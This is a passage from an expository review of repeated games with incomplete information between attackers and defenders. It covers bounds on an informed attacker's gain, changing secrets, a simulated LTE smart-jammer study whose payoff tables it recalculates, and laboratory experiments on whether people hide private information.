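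The expected change in the defender's belief is zero at each step, and the belief always stays between 0 and 1. The expected squares of its moves therefore add up to at most p(1 − p), where p is the starting belief, or 1/4 at even odds. Under that limit, the total size of n moves is largest when they are all equal, so at even odds the expected total is at most √n/2. Counting the changes in both types' probabilities doubles this bound to √n.

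Payoffs in the two-server game run from 0 to 10, and subtracting 5 from all of them lowers every value by 5 without changing the strategies. The largest payoff is then 5, so the attacker gains at most 5√n extra in total, or 5/√n per round. The per-round limit is 0.5 over 100 rounds and 0.05 over 10,000. The bound is loose for short games. Over five rounds, it allows an extra 2.24 per round, while the true figure is 0.57.

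In some games the advantage does fade this slowly. Neyman describes an example by Shmuel Zamir, with two types and two actions for each side, in which the long-run value is 0 but the n-round value never falls below a positive constant divided by √n. The attacker's total gain therefore keeps growing even as its average gain per round approaches zero.

The bound on the attacker's gain grows slowly with the number of possible secrets. With d types, the older bound on the total movement of the defender's belief over n rounds was √(n(d − 1)), and Neyman lowered it to √(2n ln d). For 1,000 types, this reduces the factor multiplying √n from about 32 to 3.7. By Neyman's bound, a defender facing 1,000 possible types needs about ten times as many rounds as one facing two types to bring the attacker's extra payoff per round down to the same level.

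*Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (Sandomirskiy, 2012) considers infinitely many types. If the prior gives enough weight to very unlikely types, the extra payoff can shrink more slowly than 1/√n. But when both sides have finitely many actions, as in the security games considered here, it is again at most a constant divided by √n, however many types there are.

### Impatient attackers

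An attacker may value an early success more than a late one, perhaps because it expects to lose access. As before, let the first round have weight λ and each later round 1 − λ times the weight of the one before. A contest that ends with probability λ after each round leads to the same calculation. The game's value approaches 2.5 as λ falls towards 0, and 5 as λ rises towards 1, when the first round carries almost all the weight.

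In the two-server game, attacking openly earns 5λ, because the attacker gains only in the first round. An occasional feint can do better. Feinting in the first round gives up 5 on average, since the guard would have stopped half of the real attacks anyway. If feints are rare, the defender believes them and leaves the valuable server open, so the attacker can take nearly 10 per round afterwards. The first-round loss has weight λ and the later gain has weight 1 − λ, so the feint is worthwhile if 10(1 − λ) > 5λ, which means λ < 2/3. Above 2/3, the expected contest is shorter than a round and a half, and the attacker should use its secret immediately.

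A mixture is best at intermediate levels of patience. At λ = 1/2, open attack and coin tossing both earn 2.5, but the attacker can guarantee 3 with the following plan:

1. In the first round, it hits the valuable server with probability 2/3, which raises the defender's belief in the server it saw attacked to 2/3.
2. In the second round, if the defender suspects the right server, the attacker hits that server half the time. If the defender suspects the wrong one, the attacker always hits the other server, which is the valuable one.
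3. If the second attack lands on the suspected server, the defender knows the secret and the attacker earns nothing more. Otherwise the belief returns to 1/2 and the attacker starts again.

Patience also decides the outcome in a model where the opponent sees each success and can leave. In *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024), one player knows exactly what the other is about to do. Each round, this player can use that knowledge to earn a payoff of 1 or miss on purpose. The opponent estimates the player's success rate from past results and leaves for good once the estimate passes a limit.

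The informed player should succeed whenever a success would keep the estimate within the limit. If the limit is 1/(m + 1), it eventually needs m deliberate misses to make room for each further success. It can then either succeed now, after which the opponent stops engaging, or miss for m rounds and then succeed twice in a row. Waiting is better if δ^m + δ^(m+1) is greater than 1, where δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With a limit of 1/2, the player should keep the opponent engaged forever if δ is above 0.62. With a limit of 1/10, δ has to be above 0.93. A somewhat less patient player may do best to go through one series of misses and then take the successes that end the opponent's engagement.

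Wang acknowledges that this opponent is mechanical. An opponent who checked for patterns would not be fooled by a run of nine misses followed by a success, which would look nothing like honest guessing. We can therefore learn from the model how an attacker should exploit a simple alarm threshold, but little about a careful defender.

### A secret that changes

If the valuable server is chosen at random before every round, the attacker can use its secret freely and average 5 forever, compared with 2.5 for a fixed secret. Many real secrets fall between these extremes, such as the location of sensitive files that a company moves from time to time.

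Renault modelled this with a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the two-server version, the valuable server stays the same from one round to the next with probability s and otherwise switches. The attacker always knows which server is currently valuable. The defender knows s and sees the attacks but not the damage.

The defender's information goes out of date in this game. If the attacker reveals the valuable server when s = 2/3, the defender is certain about the present round but only 2/3 sure about the next one and 5/9 sure about the one after. Each round multiplies the distance between the defender's belief and 1/2 by 2s − 1. This factor is 1/3 at s = 2/3, so the defender soon knows almost nothing again. At s = 0.99 it is 0.98, and the distance takes about 34 rounds to halve.

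Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, found the value of this game for s between 1/2 and 2/3. On the payoff scale used here, it is

10s / (4s − 1).

This gives 5 at s = 1/2 and 4 at s = 2/3. The attacker does best by earning as much as it can in the current round while keeping the defender indifferent about which of the two servers to guard. It does not have to consider what its attack will reveal for later rounds.

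For example, when s = 2/3 and the defender's belief is 1/2, the attacker hits the valuable server and earns 5 on average. This reveals which server was valuable, so in the next round the defender believes with probability 2/3 that the same server is valuable. If the files are still there, the attacker hits that server only half the time, and if they have moved, it always hits the other one. It earns 10/3 on average in such a round, whichever server the defender guards.

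With probability 1/3, the attack lands on the suspected server, which proves that this server was valuable, and the belief for the next round is 2/3 again. With probability 2/3, it lands on the other server, where it is equally likely to be a real attack or a feint, so the belief returns to 1/2. Over a long contest, the belief is 1/2 in 40% of rounds and 2/3 for one server in the other 60%, so the attacker averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10/3 = 4 per round.

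The defender's best strategy is simpler still, because it depends only on the last attack. The defender guards the server that was just attacked with probability 2s/(4s − 1), or 0.8 when s is 2/3. This limits the attacker's average gain to 10s/(4s − 1) for any s from 1/2 upwards. If the secret is fixed (s = 1), the limit is 3.33. A defender who kept running totals could reduce that to 2.5, while a naive learner can lose 5.

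The attacker's short-sighted strategy is no longer always optimal once the secret lasts long enough. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, proved that it is optimal up to s = 0.719 but not at a value just below 0.733. No general formula is known above that range, although Hörner and colleagues solved one isolated case near 0.759, where the same strategy is optimal again.

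| Probability that the valuable server stays the same | Attacker's long-run average |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4.29 |
| 0.667 | 4 |
| 0.759 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 2.5 |

Frequent switching does not protect the attacker if the switches are predictable. Hörner and colleagues show that the value is the same whether the files stay on their current server with probability s or 1 − s. If the files switch servers after every round, one revealed location gives away the whole sequence, and the value is 2.5, the same as if the files never moved.

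Renault proved that every game of this kind with finitely many states and actions has a long-run value. The attacker needs to hide only information that stays relevant. In one of Renault's examples, the state either moves between two possibilities or stays forever at a third, as if a company either moved its files between two servers in Paris or kept them permanently on one in Rome. The attacker can use its knowledge of which Paris server holds the files, then wait until what the defender learned from this is out of date. But the files never change city, so anything the attacker reveals about the city remains useful to the defender. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) credits Neyman with extending Renault's result to defenders who observe the attacks imperfectly.

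### Patience when the secret changes

Sorin proved that when the secret is fixed, the value never rises as the attacker becomes more patient. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) extends this to changing secrets, provided the defender's initial belief matches the long-run odds of the chain. In the two-server game, those odds are even. With s at 2/3, the value falls from 5 for an attacker who cares only about the first round towards 4 as the attacker becomes more patient.

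If the defender knows at the start where the files are, an attacker who cares only about the first round gets nothing. A more patient attacker can wait for the files to move, so its value rises from 0 towards the same limit of 4 as its patience grows.

Shaiderman measures how fast the value settles by comparing two cases. The long-run value lies between the value when the defender starts with the long-run odds and the average value when the defender starts out knowing the state. The gap between these two values closes quickly because the defender's initial knowledge soon goes out of date. If the chain can reach every state and has no fixed cycle, the value differs from its long-run value by at most a constant times λ log(1/λ). For a fixed secret, the known bound is a constant times √λ. At λ = 0.0001, with base-2 logarithms and without the constants, these expressions equal 0.0013 for the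 changing secret and 0.01 for the fixed one. Shaiderman leaves open whether these bounds are the best possible.

The steady decline also depends on how we measure the contest's length and what the defender sees. Shaiderman cites earlier examples with a fixed secret and imperfect signals in which the average value over n rounds follows no steady pattern as n grows.

### When the defender learns from outside events

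So far the defender could learn only from the attacks or the damage they do. A company can also investigate by asking its staff which files matter or auditing what each server holds. The secret then lasts only a limited time, even if the attacker never reveals anything.

Suppose the secret is fixed and, after every round, the company gets evidence that correctly identifies the valuable server with probability 0.6. The accumulated evidence eventually reveals the server, so the attacker's long-run average is 0 whatever it does. But hiding can still raise its total. If it attacks openly, it earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If it chooses its target by coin toss every round, the company has to rely on its own weak evidence, and the attacker can expect to earn about 62 in total before the company is nearly certain. The attacker has to earn this early, because hiding becomes worthless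 as the evidence builds up.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) solves a game in which the uninformed side learns in both ways. Two players watch a quantity that moves randomly between 0 and 1, and only one of them knows which end it will reach first. Either player can stop the game at any time. The informed player then pays the other an amount that generally rises with the quantity, and each would rather the other stopped first.

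The uninformed player learns from the quantity's path and from the fact that its opponent has not stopped. An informed player who knows that the quantity will reach 0 never stops, while one who knows that it will reach 1 sometimes stops, at a random moment when the quantity is at its highest point so far. Each time the quantity reaches a new high and the informed player does not stop, the uninformed player thinks it more likely that the quantity will end at 0. The uninformed player then becomes willing to stop sooner and accept a smaller payment, which is what the informed player wants.

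De Angelis and colleagues give an example with linear payoffs in which this foresight makes the informed player's average loss strictly lower than it would be if neither side knew the end point. The path reveals the end point only once the game is over, when the uninformed player can no longer use the information.

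## A test case: a jammer attacking a mobile network

Aziz and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated 4G (LTE) mobile network. The attacker is a *smart jammer*, a transmitter that learns the network's timing and then blocks a few signals that phones need. They conclude that the jammer hides its type, and sometimes imitates the other type, "for its own long-term advantage". Their payoff tables support only part of this. The jammer gains from the network not knowing its type, but it gives up almost nothing to keep its type hidden, and it would behave in nearly the same way in a single-round game.

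### The two types and their options

The defender is the base station that serves all the phones in one cell. A *Cheater* jammer has its own phone in the cell and wants to drive other users away so that its phone gets more capacity. A *Saboteur* jammer wants to do as much damage as possible and may have no phone on the network. Only the jammer knows which type it is.

In each round the jammer chooses one of five actions:

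- stay inactive
- jam the *pilot signals*, which phones need in order to decode data
- jam the pilots and the *uplink control channel*, which carries the phones' reports to the base station
- jam the pilots and the broadcast and access channels, which phones use to join the cell
- jam the pilots, the uplink control channel, the access channel and the signal that gives the format of the control data

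The base station also has five options. It can operate normally, put more power into the pilots, or *throttle* (cut the data allowance of every active phone). It can also move to another frequency, or reset its timing, which hands calls over to neighbouring cells and briefly takes the cell off the air. According to Aziz and colleagues, the attacks need only a programmable radio and a cooperating phone, and the countermeasures need no major change to the LTE standard.

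### The payoff tables

Aziz and colleagues calculated the payoffs by simulating a cell with phones at random positions and a jammer as powerful as the base station. The Cheater's payoff rises with its own data rate and falls with the number of phones that stay connected. The Saboteur's payoff falls with the number of connected phones and with their average data rate. The game is zero-sum, so the tables show only the jammer's payoffs.

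These are the payoffs to a Cheater:

| Jammer's action | Normal | Boost pilots | Throttle | Change frequency | Change timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | −1.0000 | −1.0239 | −2.2464 | −1.3840 | −1.0000 |
| Pilots | −0.9642 | −1.0029 | −2.2130 | −1.3398 | −0.9642 |
| Pilots and uplink | −0.8016 | −0.8239 | −2.0553 | −1.1366 | −0.8016 |
| Pilots, broadcast and access | −0.9714 | −1.0078 | −2.2212 | −1.3525 | −0.9714 |
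| Pilots, uplink, access and format | −0.8181 | −0.8399 | −2.0716 | −1.1610 | −0.8181 |

And these are the payoffs to a Saboteur:

| Jammer's action | Normal | Boost pilots | Throttle | Change frequency | Change timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | −1.0000 | −0.9933 | −0.5635 | −0.9128 | −1.0000 |
| Pilots | −0.9879 | −0.9805 | −0.5446 | −0.9022 | −0.9898 |
| Pilots and uplink | −0.9905 | −0.9805 | −0.4578 | −0.8849 | −0.9867 |
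| Pilots, broadcast and access | −0.9900 | −0.9827 | −0.5498 | −0.9050 | −0.9919 |
| Pilots, uplink, access and format | −0.9895 | −0.9800 | −0.4666 | −0.8880 | −0.9875 |

The jammer wants the number closest to zero. An undisturbed network gives either type −1.

If the base station knows that it faces a Cheater, it throttles, and the Cheater jams the pilots and the uplink. The complete-information value is −2.0553. If the base station knows that it faces a Saboteur, it operates normally with probability 0.59 and resets its timing with probability 0.41, while the Saboteur splits its attacks almost equally between the pilots alone and the four-signal attack. The complete-information value in this case is −0.9887.

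Throttling is the base station's best response to a Cheater but its worst response to a Saboteur. Even if a Saboteur does nothing, throttling raises its payoff from −1 to −0.5635, an increase of about 80% of the most a Saboteur can gain. Jamming a network operating normally raises the Saboteur's payoff by only 0.012. In this model, then, a Saboteur does most of its damage by provoking the base station into cutting off its own users.

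### What the simulated players did

Both sides used the linear programs that Li and Shamma developed. In each round, each side looked four rounds ahead, chose an action and recalculated. Here p is the prior probability that the jammer is a Cheater.

The Cheater jammed the pilots and the uplink at every prior. When p was 0.25 or more, the base station learned nothing from this, because a Saboteur would have done the same. At lower priors, the base station's belief that the jammer was a Cheater rose to 0.25 in the first round and stayed there, even when it had started at 0.05.

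The Saboteur copied the Cheater's attack whenever p was 0.25 or more. Between 0.10 and 0.25, it went through a transition and eventually revealed its type. At 0.10 or below, it revealed its type and switched to the two attacks that suit a known Saboteur.

The base station's response also depended on the prior. When p was between 0.25 and 0.30, it always changed frequency. When p was about 0.35 or higher, it also throttled. Once a Saboteur had revealed itself, the base station mostly switched at random between normal operation and timing changes.

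Aziz and colleagues say that the Saboteur tricks the base station into believing it faces a Cheater. At p = 0.5, however, the base station's belief stays at 0.5. It throttles while still considering both types equally likely, because it would lose more by sparing a Cheater than by throttling a Saboteur.

### Recalculating the game

The following figures are new calculations from the two published tables, not results that Aziz and colleagues report.

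For a Cheater, jamming the pilots and the uplink beats every other action, whatever the base station does. For a Saboteur, the same attack is either the best or within 0.0026 of the best. A jammer that wants to hide its type can therefore use this attack in every round and lose almost nothing.

When both types do so, only three of the base station's responses matter, and the jammer's average payoffs against them are:

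- normal operation: −0.9905 + 0.1889p
- changing frequency: −0.8849 − 0.2517p
- throttling: −0.4578 − 1.5975p

The base station chooses whichever is lowest. For p above about 0.06, this minimum is the non-revealing value u(p). It rises to a peak of −0.945 at p = 0.24, falls slowly until p = 0.32 and then drops steeply.

The base station's best response changes at the two turning points. Switching from normal operation to a new frequency lowers a Cheater's payoff by 0.335 and raises a Saboteur's by 0.106, so the switch is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.24. Switching from a new frequency to throttling lowers a Cheater's payoff by 0.919 and raises a Saboteur's by 0.427, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.32. The simulated thresholds, which are all multiples of 0.05, are close to these figures.

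The next table compares a jammer that hides completely with one whose type the base station knows. A known Cheater earns −2.055 and a known Saboteur −0.989.

| p | Best response to a hidden jammer | Hidden Cheater earns | Hidden Saboteur earns | Average if hidden | Average if known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Normal | −0.802 | −0.991 | −0.972 | −1.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.28 | Change frequency | −1.137 | −0.885 | −0.955 | −1.287 | 0.332 |
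| 0.50 | Throttle | −2.055 | −0.458 | −1.257 | −1.522 | 0.265 |
| 0.75 | Throttle | −2.055 | −0.458 | −1.656 | −1.789 | 0.133 |

At even odds, the base station throttles in case it faces a Cheater. A Saboteur then earns 0.531 more than it would if its type were known, while a Cheater earns no more. At p = 0.10, the base station expects a Saboteur and operates normally, so a Cheater gains 1.254 by hiding its type and a Saboteur loses slightly. Both types gain only in the narrow range of p where the base station changes frequency.

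Above p = 0.24, a jammer that did not know its own type could use the same attack in every round and expect the same payoff as one that did. The gain therefore comes entirely from the base station's uncertainty, as in the two-server game. Aziz and colleagues instead attribute the jammer's success to its superior information.

### Why the Saboteur sometimes reveals itself

When p is below 0.24, a Saboteur has little reason to hide. The base station would operate normally against a hidden jammer, so a Saboteur earns −0.9905 by copying the Cheater, compared with −0.9887 if its type were known. But a Cheater benefits greatly from the base station's uncertainty. The best long-run plan, averaged over both types, is a lottery of the kind concavification describes, which splits the belief between 0 and 0.24.

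At p = 0.05, for example, the Saboteur should copy the Cheater with probability about 1/6 and otherwise reveal itself. A base station that sees the pilots-and-uplink attack then raises its belief that the jammer is a Cheater from 0.05 to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that the simulated Cheater produced.

The dissertation behind the study, *Resilience of LTE Networks Against Smart Jamming Attacks* (Aziz, 2017), treats such increases as misinformation. In its simulations, which gave slightly more weight to later rounds, a Saboteur could raise the belief in a Cheater above the prior when p was between 0.15 and 0.25. The belief can rise in a single contest, but not on average if the base station knows the jammer's plan.

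The Saboteur reveals itself because the prior is low. Aziz and colleagues also say that the base station forces it to do so by changing frequency, but this can't happen in their model, because the jammer's algorithm ignores the base station's moves. A frequency change also wouldn't give the Saboteur a reason to stop imitating the Cheater, since the Cheater's attack is its best reply to one.

This choice matters little, because the lottery improves on complete hiding by at most 0.0014 per round. Such a small difference could be due to chance in the random simulations behind the payoff tables, for which Aziz and colleagues give no margins of error. Calculating the strategies adds some uncertainty too. When Aziz and colleagues gave later rounds more weight, the Saboteur kept up its disguise down to p = 0.15 instead of 0.25. With that weighting, Li and Shamma's error bound for a four-round look-ahead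 allows a loss of up to about 0.014 per round, ten times the lottery's largest gain. We can therefore learn little about real jammers from the exact prior at which the Saboteur gives itself away.

### Whether the advantage is long-term

The simulation hardly tests patient play, because the first round carries 90% of the total weight, the second 9% and all later rounds together 1%. Aziz and colleagues weight the rounds in the same way as Li and Shamma and set λ, which they call the discount factor, to 0.90. Each round therefore counts only 10% as much as the one before, whereas in much of economics a discount factor of 0.90 would mean that it counts 90% as much.

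The base station's strategy takes about 12 rounds to settle, and the rounds after that carry only a trillionth of the total weight. The first four rounds carry 99.99% of the weight, which is why looking further than four rounds ahead gave almost the same results. For a patient jammer with λ at 0.01, the first four rounds would carry less than 4%.

The jammer's behaviour is nevertheless right for a patient attacker, and the payoff tables are enough to prove it. Take p = 0.5:

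1. If the jammer attacks the pilots and the uplink in every round, it averages at least −1.257 per round, whatever the base station does.
2. If the base station throttles in every round, neither type can do better than it does with that same attack, so the jammer averages at most −1.257.
3. The value is therefore −1.257 in a contest of any length and for any degree of patience.

The same argument works for every p from 0.24 upwards, except that a frequency change replaces throttling when p is below 0.32. Throughout this range u is concave, so the jammer also gains nothing by revealing its type later. Below 0.24, the one-round value and the long-run value differ by less than 0.0015.

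As a partial check in the dissertation, Aziz also scored the contests by their plain average over rounds, although the strategies still came from the program for impatient players. This made little difference to how the strategies performed, as we would expect if the value does not depend on patience.

The jammer thus never faces the informed player's dilemma, because both of its types want to use the same attack, unlike the two types in the two-server game. When the base station throttles or changes frequency, copying the Cheater is the Saboteur's best reply even if the contest ends immediately, so the Saboteur sacrifices nothing for the future. The study is a good example of an attacker profiting from a defender's uncertainty over a long contest, but it is not evidence that an attacker should accept losses now to protect a secret.

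### A base station that does not watch

Aziz and colleagues also tried a simpler defence called the "expected" strategy, in which the base station ignores the jammer's actions. In each round it plays its best strategy against a known Cheater with probability p and its best strategy against a known Saboteur with probability 1 − p. When p = 0.5, it throttles half the time, operates normally about 30% of the time and resets its timing about 20% of the time.

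In their simulations, this algorithm did better than the main one against a Saboteur when p was 0.30 or more, and against a Cheater when p was 0.30 or less. They explain that a base station cannot be deceived by a jammer it does not watch, and they describe the two algorithms as complementary.

The base station cannot choose its algorithm according to the jammer's type, though, because it does not know the type. It has to judge a strategy by the average over both. At even odds, if each type makes its best reply, the payoff tables give:

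| Base station's strategy | Cheater earns | Saboteur earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always throttle | −2.055 | −0.458 | −1.257 |
| "Expected" strategy | −1.428 | −0.723 | −1.076 |

With the simpler strategy, the base station does 0.27 better against a Saboteur but 0.63 worse against a Cheater, so on average it loses 0.18 per round. The loss is largest, at 0.22, when p is about 0.65.

Like always throttling and always changing frequency, it has the practical advantage that the base station need not identify each attack. For any p of 0.24 or more, one of those two defences is already the best possible, so the base station needs neither the linear programs nor a record of past attacks.

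Aziz and colleagues consider it a weakness that their main algorithm does badly against a Cheater when the base station assigns a low probability to that type. Any optimal defence would share this weakness, because it lets the less likely type gain more to keep the attacker's average gain low, as the sloping caps do in the two-server game.

### Throttling and the zero-sum assumption

The jammer's secret is what it wants. In a true zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so this secret must also concern the defender's losses. Aziz and colleagues therefore change the base station's goal with the jammer's type. Against a Saboteur, the goal is a high average data rate for the base station's users. Against a Cheater, the goal is to keep the Cheater's data rate down and users connected, and honest users' data rates do not count. Throttling everyone therefore looks like a success in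 the model, although a real operator would be slowing down all of its own customers.

They chose this zero-sum model because they knew of no practical way to compute the uninformed side's best strategy in a game that is not zero-sum. Aziz's dissertation includes an earlier model in which each side has its own goals and costs. In it, throttling gives the base station between −781 and −758, while every other response gives it between −49 and 10, whichever type of jammer it faces. The earlier model assumes weaker jamming and weights the goals differently, so its payoffs are not comparable with the zero-sum model's. But no base station with those payoffs would throttle for long, and Aziz notes that a threat to throttle indefinitely would not be credible because throttling harms the network too.

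If throttling is removed from the zero-sum tables, the base station's best response at even odds is to change frequency, whether or not it knows that it faces a Cheater. The jammer's gain from hiding then falls from 0.27 to 0.05 per round. Most of the advantage in the study therefore comes from throttling, which a real operator might never use in this way.

### What a real base station could see

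The main algorithm assumes that the base station sees exactly which signals the jammer attacked in each round. Aziz and colleagues argue that the base station could tell the attacks apart when reception is good and make reasonable estimates when it is poor. Aziz is more doubtful in the dissertation, writing that the assumption of perfectly visible actions "cannot be realistically made" in this setting. A base station sees how many phones are connected and how fast their data flows, but it gets no reports from the phones that the attack has cut off, and those reports would be the most useful.

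Poor visibility matters less here than it would in the two-server game. When p is 0.24 or higher, both types of jammer attack in the same way and the base station's best defence is fixed, so observing the attacks better would not help it. At even odds, however, a base station that learned the jammer's type, and so its aim, could lower the jammer's average payoff by 0.265 per round.

The study is a simulation with one cell, one jammer and two types. It uses no field data, and Aziz did not test the algorithms on experimental equipment, which would have required rebuilding much of an LTE network. The base station must detect the jamming before it can use any of these strategies. The journal version, *Resilience of LTE eNode B against smart jammer* (Aziz, Li and colleagues, 2020), repeats the conclusion about the jammer's long-term advantage.

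### Identifying a jammer that does not plan

Three of the same researchers had earlier reached a more hopeful result for the network. Aziz, Shamma and Stüber (2017), in *Jammer-Type Estimation in LTE With a Smart Jammer Repeated Game*, had the base station work out the jammer's type by provoking it. The dissertation describes the procedure:

1. The base station compares the number of connected phones with the usual number. If the number is normal, it concludes that there is no jammer.
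2. If the number is unusually low, it throttles all phones for 120 milliseconds. A Cheater gains nothing from jamming while its own phone is throttled, so it should stop. If the jamming continues, the base station concludes that it faces a Saboteur.
3. If the jamming stops, the base station changes frequency for another 120 milliseconds. A Cheater's phone receives the instruction to move, so the Cheater can follow, whereas a Saboteur without a phone is left jamming the old frequency. If the jamming resumes, the base station concludes that it faces a Cheater.
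4. If it does not resume, the base station guesses between a Saboteur and no jammer, using fixed odds.

With an initial detection period of 160 milliseconds and a jammer as strong as the base station, the procedure gave the right answer 68% of the time for Cheaters and 61% for Saboteurs. With no jammer, it was right 63% of the time. The procedure took 324 milliseconds on average. Halving the initial detection period to 80 milliseconds shortened this to 267 milliseconds but reduced the success rate against Cheaters to 52%.

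This jammer is short-sighted. It responds to the base station's observed behaviour with whatever action gains it the most immediately, and ignores what that action will reveal. The procedure does not protect against a jammer that plans ahead. A Saboteur that kept a phone on the network could stop jamming whenever throttling began, and the base station would no longer identify it in the second step.

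Short-sighted jammers also did badly over longer contests. In the dissertation's model in which the two sides have separate goals, Aziz gave both sides rules for repeated play and assumed that the base station had correctly identified the jammer's type. Against a Cheater, the base station's average payoff improved from −3.5 in a single round to −2.34 in repeated play, while the Cheater's fell from 87.5 to −1.25. Against a Saboteur, the base station's payoff improved from −7 to −2.74, while the Saboteur's fell from 0 to −2.40.

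The 2017 and 2019 studies therefore differ in more than whether the jammer plans ahead. The 2017 jammer reacts without planning, faces a base station that can test it, and incurs a penalty for jamming. The 2019 jammer plans ahead and incurs no penalty for its attacks. Comparing their results cannot show how much planning alone helped the jammer.

### Other hidden attackers

In some jamming models, the defender learns a different secret. In *Anti-jamming Strategy Versus a Low-Power Jamming Attack*, the members of a network do not know whether they face an intelligent jammer or a random one that could pass for background noise. They revise their beliefs after each attack to make later attacks less effective. In *A Jamming Game with Rival-Type Uncertainty*, the secret is also the opponent's intelligence. Each player knows only the probability that the rival observes their move and replies to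 it rather than choosing at the same time.

The network may also have private information. *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) studies contests in which each side has a private type, using the jamming of underwater sensors as an example. Each player must track what its own actions have revealed and a running total for each type its opponent might be. Li and colleagues show how to compute both sides' strategies for a fixed number of rounds and approximate them for discounted contests. They also note that an endless contest scored by its average payoff may have no value when both sides have private information.

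In a more recent model of network intrusion, the defender cannot learn at all. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) considers an intruder who is already inside a company's network and is moving from machine to machine towards a critical one. The defender places a limited number of detectors at random times. If a detector finds the intruder, it removes the intruder's access there, but the defender receives no alert before it has to place the detectors again. Each time, it therefore treats the intruder as equally likely to be at any possible location.

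The intruder's secret is its position, which changes as it advances, and the defender cannot use the intruder's past moves against it. Like the attacker in the two-server game whose defender keeps no logs, the intruder therefore has no reason to mislead anyone. The important factor in this model is how much the intruder knows about the detectors. Kouam and Rass compare an intruder who knows exactly where the detectors are with one who has only a probability for each location and one who knows nothing about their locations. They tested their methods on maps of possible attacks on a demonstration network and two industrial robots, and found that optimised detector placement clearly outperformed simpler rules. The payoff is the probability that the intruder reaches its target before the defender's next move, so the model leaves out any benefit from staying hidden for longer.

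## Whether people hide information when it pays

The attackers so far have been modelled with equations or computer programs. Economists have also had people play the two-server game, and these players have to work out for themselves that the obvious attack can be a mistake.

A two-round version of the game appears in *Equilibrium and reinforcement learning in private-information games* (Feltovich, 1999) and *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games* (Feltovich, 2000). In theory, informed players should save the secret for the second round, but Jacquemet and Koessler report that Feltovich's informed players used it too much and earned less than predicted.

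That result suggested that knowing the secret might leave an attacker worse off in a longer game, because an attacker who always uses it earns less than one who chooses by coin toss. Psychologists use the term *curse of knowledge* for the difficulty of reasoning as if one did not know something.

### The Strasbourg experiment

Jacquemet and Koessler tested this idea at the University of Strasbourg in June 2007, with 158 volunteers playing in pairs. The two-server game was played by 33 pairs, the full-revelation game by 12 and the partial-revelation game by 11. As a control, another 23 pairs played the two-server game with neither player informed.

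Everyone kept the same partner and role for 20 games. The games lasted from one to five rounds, with four of each length in mixed order. After each game, both players learned the attacker's type and their payoffs. The players earned one euro per point, based on their average scores in three games drawn at random. Those in the two-server games also received five euros for taking part.

The attacker's average payoffs per round in the two-server game were:

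| Rounds | Theory, informed | Observed, informed | Observed, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.53 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.10 |

Informed players earned more than the control group at every game length. Over two rounds, they earned clearly less than theory predicts, as Feltovich's players had. They also earned less than predicted over five rounds, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

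How much informed players gained from the secret over five rounds depends on the comparison. They earned 0.55 more than the control group, almost exactly the 0.57 that theory predicts. But an uninformed player can guarantee an average of 2.5 by tossing a coin, and the informed players beat that by only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. The control group's low average may also be partly bad luck. Even if all 23 pairs had tossed coins, their average over the five-round games would have had a standard error of about 0.2.

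The 2011 working paper, which reports these figures, concluded that the value of information matched theory "in most instances". In the version published in 2013, Jacquemet and Koessler write instead that the value does not always match the prediction but behaves as the theory requires: it is never negative, it falls as games get longer, and it stays between the long-run value and the one-shot value. The rise from 3.14 to 3.53 in the table is an exception to this fall, and the working paper attributes it to the unusually low two-round average.

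### How much the players gave away

The next table shows how often informed players attacked the valuable server. The figures in brackets are the rates implied by the optimal strategies Jacquemet and Koessler calculated.

| Length of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 89% (50%) | 98% (100%) | | | |
| 3 rounds | 79% (50%) | 87% (50%) | 95% (100%) | | |
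| 4 rounds | 73% (57%) | 73% (57%) | 89% (57%) | 98% (100%) | |
| 5 rounds | 58% (50%) | 71% (57%) | 74% (57%) | 85% (57%) | 98% (100%) |

The players understood that a secret is worth more when more rounds remain. They used it less in the first round of longer games, and in five-round games their opening attacks were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. But they then started using it too early. By the fourth of five rounds, they were attacking the valuable server 85% of the time, when they should still have been hiding what they knew almost completely.

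A careful defender could have exploited this. Suppose the defender knew these percentages and applied Bayes' rule, and that each attack was independent of earlier ones given the type. The attacker's calculated average is then about 2.8 in the two-round game and about 2.3 in the games of three, four and five rounds. In the longer games, the attacker would have done better by tossing a coin, which averages 2.5. The curse of knowledge did not appear in the results partly because the actual defenders were less effective than this.

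The defenders did learn from the attacks, though. Attackers who had hit the valuable server in every earlier round earned only about 1.5 in the next one, while those who had hit the worthless server every time earned about 6.2. An honest first attack gains 5 on average and a feint gains nothing, so the two-round totals are about 6.5 for starting honestly and 6.2 for starting with a feint. In theory, both totals should be 7.5. The comparison is rough because the averages pool games of different lengths, but it suggests that attackers in the shortest repeated games did not overlook an easy profit from feints.

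### When the secret should be used

In the full-revelation game, attackers should use their secret from the start, and they did so at least 94% of the time in every round. Over five rounds they averaged 4.21, compared with a theoretical value of 4.20.

The partial-revelation game seems harder, because the best long-run plan is a lottery in which each type chooses its usual action with probability 3/4. In games of three or more rounds, informed players chose that action between 66% and 89% of the time before the last round. Their payoffs averaged 4.45 in three-round games, 4.60 in four-round games and 4.75 in five-round games, all close to the predicted 4.5.

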